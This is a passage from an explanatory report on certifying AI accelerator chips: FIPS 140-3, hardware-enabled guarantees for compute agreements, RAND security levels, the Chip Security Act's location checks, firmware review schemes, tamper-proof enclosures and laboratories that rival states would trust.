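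Even the highest FIPS 140 rating, Level 4, leaves some of these doubts. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, count four devices on sale with this rating, made by IBM and Private Machines. Nobody has publicly broken them, although someone broke an older IBM model. But their makers publish little about how the protection works, and Petrie and Aarne cannot tell how well it would withstand a state-backed attacker.

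The critics are right about deliberate threats, but that is no reason to abandon certificates. A buyer who dropped the FIPS 140-3 requirement would lose a useful check on the cryptography without gaining any protection against backdoors.

### New standards for governing AI through hardware

Some researchers want to use accelerators to support international agreements on AI, for example by proving that nobody used them to train a model above an agreed size. Rival governments, as well as customers, would then have to trust the hardware.

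*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip and its memory in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler chip called a guarantee processor. This processor would watch the data going in and out and sign statements about the work, such as the total amount of computation, without revealing the model. It would erase its secret keys if someone opened the enclosure. In a stricter version, the participating governments could agree on rules that the processor would enforce.

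They report that policymakers often cannot require such features because no applicable standards exist, for example for tamper protection suited to AI chips. FIPS 140-3 Level 4 and the smartcard evaluations cover tamper protection, but mainly for small devices that produce little heat. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a process similar to FIPS 140-3 could certify the guarantee processor.

They also want users to depend less on the maker's honesty. The guarantee processor's design would be public, and examiners could compare it with scans of randomly chosen chips. This is more realistic than imaging a whole GPU, because the processor would be much smaller and simpler. Another option is to buy guarantee processors from three manufacturers, give them the same instructions and accept the majority's answer. If each has an independent probability *q* of being compromised, the probability that at least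 two are is

3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³.

With *q* at 5 per cent, this is about 0.7 per cent. But the chance that at least one of the three is compromised rises to 14 per cent, and Petrie and Aarne warn that a single compromised processor might be able to sabotage the accelerator. The formula also fails if all three manufacturers use the same foundry or design tool.

These are still mostly proposals. One prototype measures an accelerator's power use, but a full version would need years of development. The researchers accept that early versions may have to compromise on security.

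### RAND's security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by the American research institute RAND, defines five security levels for AI developers by the attackers each level should stop. Level 1 should stop amateurs, and Level 3 should stop criminal groups and insiders. Level 4 should stop the standard operations of leading state hacking organisations. RAND compares such an operation to 100 experts working for a year with $10 million. Level 5 should stop the same organisations' top-priority operations, and the draft SL5 standard is named after this level.

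A buyer can compare the effort behind a certificate with the effort available to the attacker they have in mind. ENISA expects laboratories to spend about three person-months testing a new smartcard chip at the strictest Common Criteria level. RAND's Level 4 attacker has about 1,200 person-months, or 400 times as much. The attacker would not spend all of that time on one chip, but could spend far more on it than the laboratory did.

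RAND's levels are less useful for choosing a particular GPU. They describe everything that protects a model, including staff, buildings and software, so a developer could reach Level 3 with a mediocre chip and excellent controls around it. No authority certifies the levels either, so a developer that claims to have reached one is usually judging itself.

### The Chip Security Act

US lawmakers are close to requiring a form of security for exported accelerators. The Chip Security Act is meant to stop smuggling by verifying where chips are, and it does not address whether they are free of flaws and backdoors. The original Senate text (US Congress) gave the Commerce Department 180 days to require location verification. A House committee approved a revised bill by 42 votes to 0, and the latest action recorded in The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act* dates from 26 March 2026. The Korea Times' *US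 lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reports that the Act was in the Senate's version of the annual defence bill by November.

On 3 December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include the Act in the final defence bill, according to Eastland in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. Congress still had to pass the whole bill, and the president had to sign it. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the Act will probably become law.

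The most detailed text is the House Rules Committee's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), which the bill's sponsor offered in June. Eastland's sources describe later changes as minimal, but the final wording may differ. The amendment gives the Commerce Department a year to require a "chip security mechanism" for exported data-centre accelerators. The mechanism could be a regular inspection, a signed statement from a US-based company that it still controls all its chips, or a location check by software or firmware.

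Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground* explains how a location check can work. A server at a known place sends a message to the GPU, which replies with its signed identity. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds, the GPU is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler cannot make the signal travel faster than light, though a slow network makes the estimate less precise.

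The smuggler could instead steal the GPU's identity key. A computer near the server could then use the key to impersonate the GPU while the GPU ran in another country. Product certification would be useful here, because a demanding evaluation of the processor that holds the key would show how hard the key is to extract. The H100's certificate is only at Level 2, which provides little evidence of whether the key would be safe from a smuggler who owns the chip and has months to attack it.

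The amendment does not mention FIPS 140-3, Common Criteria or any other independent evaluation of the chip, but it orders studies that might produce similar evidence. The Commerce Department would have to examine ways to prevent tampering, estimate what it would cost an attacker to defeat them on a large scale, and check whether they introduce new vulnerabilities. It might also support work on tracing materials through a product's life.

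In its 2025 post, NVIDIA objects most strongly to hardware kill switches. The amendment states that it does not direct the department to require a kill switch or physical changes to a chip for location checks. This is weaker than a ban, because the same passage leaves the department's other enforcement powers intact.

The Center for Cybersecurity Policy opposes the Act, arguing that it could create new vulnerabilities in American chips. Software that reports a chip's location and accepts outside instructions does give attackers another target, but the objection does not apply to inspections or inventories, which the June text also allows. An industry group that includes NVIDIA had called tracking untested and possibly infeasible, but on 30 November 2026 NVIDIA announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the US to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence.

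In 2025, NVIDIA contrasted hidden hardware controls with optional software that the user controls. Fleet Intelligence is no longer optional for these customers, though it is not a backdoor, because NVIDIA has announced what it does. Foreign governments now have a better reason to ask what else NVIDIA's software could do. An independent review of the software's source code would show this better than any of the three certifications.

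### Other schemes for firmware and the supply chain

Other schemes address problems that the three certifications leave open. One is SAFE, a programme of firmware reviews run by the Open Compute Project, through which cloud companies share hardware designs. A device maker hires an approved security company to read the firmware's source code and issue a short signed report. The report gives the cryptographic fingerprint of the reviewed firmware and lists the flaws that remain. A cloud operator can compare that fingerprint with the one in the device's attestation report to check whether the device is running the reviewed version. This would help with firmware that changes every few months. But the maker still pays the reviewer and agrees the scope, and the review does not cover the silicon.

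Caliptra is an open-source root of trust developed by AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA. Chip makers can build its circuits into their products, where it holds the identity key and measures the first firmware. Anyone can study the published design, so a mistake like the one in Infineon's secret RSA library would be less likely to go unnoticed for years. Petrie and colleagues suggest Caliptra as a starting point for a guarantee processor. However, a published design does not prove that the foundry built it faithfully, and the rest of the chip remains secret. A flaw in Caliptra could also affect several makers at once.

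NIST's guidelines on firmware resilience, SP 800-193 (2018), recommend more than secure boot. A device should accept only authorised firmware, detect corruption and be able to restore a good copy. These measures help against an attacker who damages firmware to put a data centre out of service. But NIST doesn't certify devices against the guidelines, so makers generally assess their own products. Malicious firmware signed with a stolen key would also count as authorised.

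ISO/IEC 20243 addresses tampered and counterfeit parts with practices for making products and buying components, such as vetting suppliers, tracing parts and controlling access to them. Companies can be certified through their own assessment or an independent one. The standard is more specific about the supply chain than ISO/IEC 27001, but assessors do not open any chips under either standard.

The US Defense Department goes further by accrediting trusted suppliers for military chips, including designers, mask makers, foundries and packaging companies. Like a Common Criteria site audit, accreditation makes sabotage less likely but hardly any easier to detect. The accredited foundries have mostly offered much older processes than the one TSMC uses for the H100, so buyers of leading accelerators have not been able to rely on this accreditation.

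There is little public evidence that current accelerators benefit from these schemes. The H100 uses NVIDIA's own root of trust, not Caliptra. All four companies behind Caliptra design accelerators, so later chips may well contain it, but a company's support doesn't mean a particular GPU uses it. Microchip advertises that its root-of-trust controllers, the kind of part found on some H100 boards, follow SP 800-193. At best, this covers the firmware the controller protects, not everything the GPU runs. SAFE reports are public, so a buyer can look for one that matches the firmware on a specific device.

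### A protection profile for accelerators

Existing Common Criteria profiles cover servers and small security components, but not AI accelerators, which fall between the two. A dedicated profile could apply the smartcard approach to the processor that holds the identity key and a less demanding one to the rest of the package.

| Subject | Possible requirement |
|---|---|
| Boundary | The compute dies, the memory stacks and the wiring between them are all in the target of evaluation |
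| Attackers | The machine's operator counts as a possible attacker |
| Separation of users | The device clears every memory between users, and the evaluator tries to cause bit flips |
| Firmware | Each release gets a quick independent review, and the maker marks certified versions in its published reference values |
| Links between chips | The device encrypts PCIe and GPU-to-GPU traffic and can change keys during use |
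| Physical attack | The key-holding processor passes AVA_VAN.5, and the evaluator tries cheap devices that intercept traffic |
| Supply chain | Evaluators audit the foundry and packaging sites, and examine chips bought through ordinary channels |

Making the whole package the target of evaluation would correct the problem critics complain about most. The evaluator could concentrate on the parts that separate users, handle keys or move data, instead of examining all 80 billion transistors equally closely. NVIDIA would still have to get design documents from its memory suppliers.

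The physical tests should include voltage glitching, a brief disturbance of the power supply. According to Petrie and Aarne, the most common physical attack on secure boot is to install altered firmware and apply a glitch just as the chip checks the signature. The chip may then accept the firmware. One defence is to repeat the check. If a glitch succeeds once in 100 attempts, two independent checks reduce this to once in 10,000. An operator who can restart a GPU every minute would still expect to succeed in about a week, so the chip also has to detect the disturbance or limit the number of attempts.

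The firmware requirement would need a faster process than the current one. A reviewer could examine only the changes in each release and publish the result within weeks, much as reviewers do under SAFE. This would provide less assurance than a full evaluation, but customers would at least be running firmware that an outsider had examined.

Buying samples through ordinary channels would prevent the maker from selecting clean chips for the laboratory, but a customer worried about being targeted with compromised chips would have to send the laboratory some of its own. Comparing the samples with their layouts under a microscope would require better methods than those available now.

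The assumption that developers are honest is the hardest to remove. A profile could list the maker as a threat, but no evaluator could promise to have found everything the maker had hidden. A more honest profile would require specific evidence, such as public source code for the root of trust, and state that the remaining risk is unknown.

A profile would also need buyers who require it. Large cloud companies and governments could do so, but while accelerators are scarce, a maker can sell to someone else. Petrie and colleagues suggest adding requirements for tamper protection and attestation to US security rules for government cloud services and to purchases for high-security uses. These buyers already expect to pay for certified products, so they are a sensible place to start.

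### Heat, bandwidth and sealed enclosures

The tamper-proof enclosures that protect small cryptographic devices are hard to adapt to accelerators. A typical enclosure surrounds the device with a fine conductive mesh. Sensors measure the mesh's electrical properties, and if someone drills through the mesh, the device erases its keys. A battery keeps the sensors working when the main power is off.

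An NVIDIA B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts of heat, which has to escape through or around that barrier. If the mesh sits between the chip and its cooler, it must be very thin and conduct heat well. If it surrounds the cooler too, air or liquid has to pass through it, and a probe could enter through any opening. Petrie and Aarne suggest forcing the air through metal-coated foam that blocks any straight path. Liquid cooling may be easier to secure, because a closed loop inside the enclosure could transfer its heat to a second loop outside without liquid crossing the barrier.

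The more GPUs an enclosure holds, the more likely it is also to need repair. If each GPU has a 5 per cent chance of failing in a year, an illustrative figure, an enclosure with eight GPUs has a 34 per cent chance of needing repair that year, and a sealed rack of 72 has a 98 per cent chance. The operator would have to either open the enclosure, which defeats its purpose, or install spare GPUs in advance and leave the broken ones inside.

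Small enclosures avoid this but leave more data travelling outside, where it needs encryption. Petrie and Aarne estimate the cost by assuming about 75 operations to encrypt and authenticate each byte, and comparing this with the H100's maximum of 1.98 × 10¹⁵ simple operations per second. NVLink carries up to 900 gigabytes per second, so the share of the chip's computing power needed is

(900 × 10⁹ × 75) / (1.98 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 3%.

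The same calculation gives about 11 per cent for memory traffic and 0.5 per cent for PCIe. Dedicated encryption circuits would probably be more efficient. An enclosure around the whole package would keep memory traffic inside, so the maker would only have to encrypt the links to other devices. Blackwell already encrypts NVLink, which suggests bandwidth is a smaller obstacle than heat.

A guarantee processor that inspects all the traffic would face a harder bandwidth problem, because it would have to keep up with the accelerator and improve with each generation. Petrie and Aarne suggest putting it in the network card, where traffic is much slower. Only the accelerator's exchanges with the wider network pass through the card, but the card can also read the accelerator's memory directly.

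Tamper-evident protection would be quicker to introduce. Data centres could use seals and continuous video, as inspectors of nuclear material do, and check the devices regularly. Attackers have reportedly defeated some older seals, but it would be hard to open thousands of GPUs without leaving a sign. This approach would suit agreements that allow inspections, but it would not protect a customer from an operator who controls the cameras and opens one GPU to steal its key.

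New hardware would also take years to reach most data centres. Petrie and Aarne expect makers to need one to four years to add security features to all leading designs. Older chips would then stay useful for advanced AI for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If makers began at the start of 2027, the new chips would replace the old ones between late 2030 and late 2034.

### Laboratories that rival states would trust

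Even a good profile would not settle a dispute like the one over the H20 unless both governments trusted the laboratory. The United States and Canada run the FIPS 140-3 programme, and China does not belong to the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement. A Chinese regulator has little reason to accept an American laboratory's verdict on an NVIDIA chip, just as an American agency has little reason to accept a Chinese verdict on Huawei's Ascend.

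Each side could examine the chips in its own laboratory. The UK tried something similar with Huawei's telecoms equipment. Huawei paid for a centre where security-cleared staff read its source code, supervised by a board led by British officials. In 2019, the board reported serious problems, mostly poor engineering rather than sabotage, and said it could give only limited assurance that the risks to national security were manageable. The arrangement worked in that it produced an unwelcome verdict, but the staff had trouble confirming that the code they read was the code running in the networks.

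An equivalent centre for NVIDIA's GPUs in China would be harder to set up. NVIDIA would have to show its most valuable designs to specialists in a country that is trying to build competing chips, and US export rules might well forbid it. Petrie and colleagues propose reducing the problem by publishing only the guarantee processor's design and keeping the accelerator's design secret. Later, governments would review the processor's design together, watch its production and take random samples apart. Several states would also have to sign each firmware update, so no single government could order the maker to add a backdoor.

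In a joint examination, a laboratory working for a rival state might pass any flaw it finds to that state's intelligence service and declare the chip sound, whereas one working for a customer normally reports the flaw. Each side has some reason to get flaws fixed if both use the same chips, but if only one does, as with the H20, the other may prefer to leave them in place.
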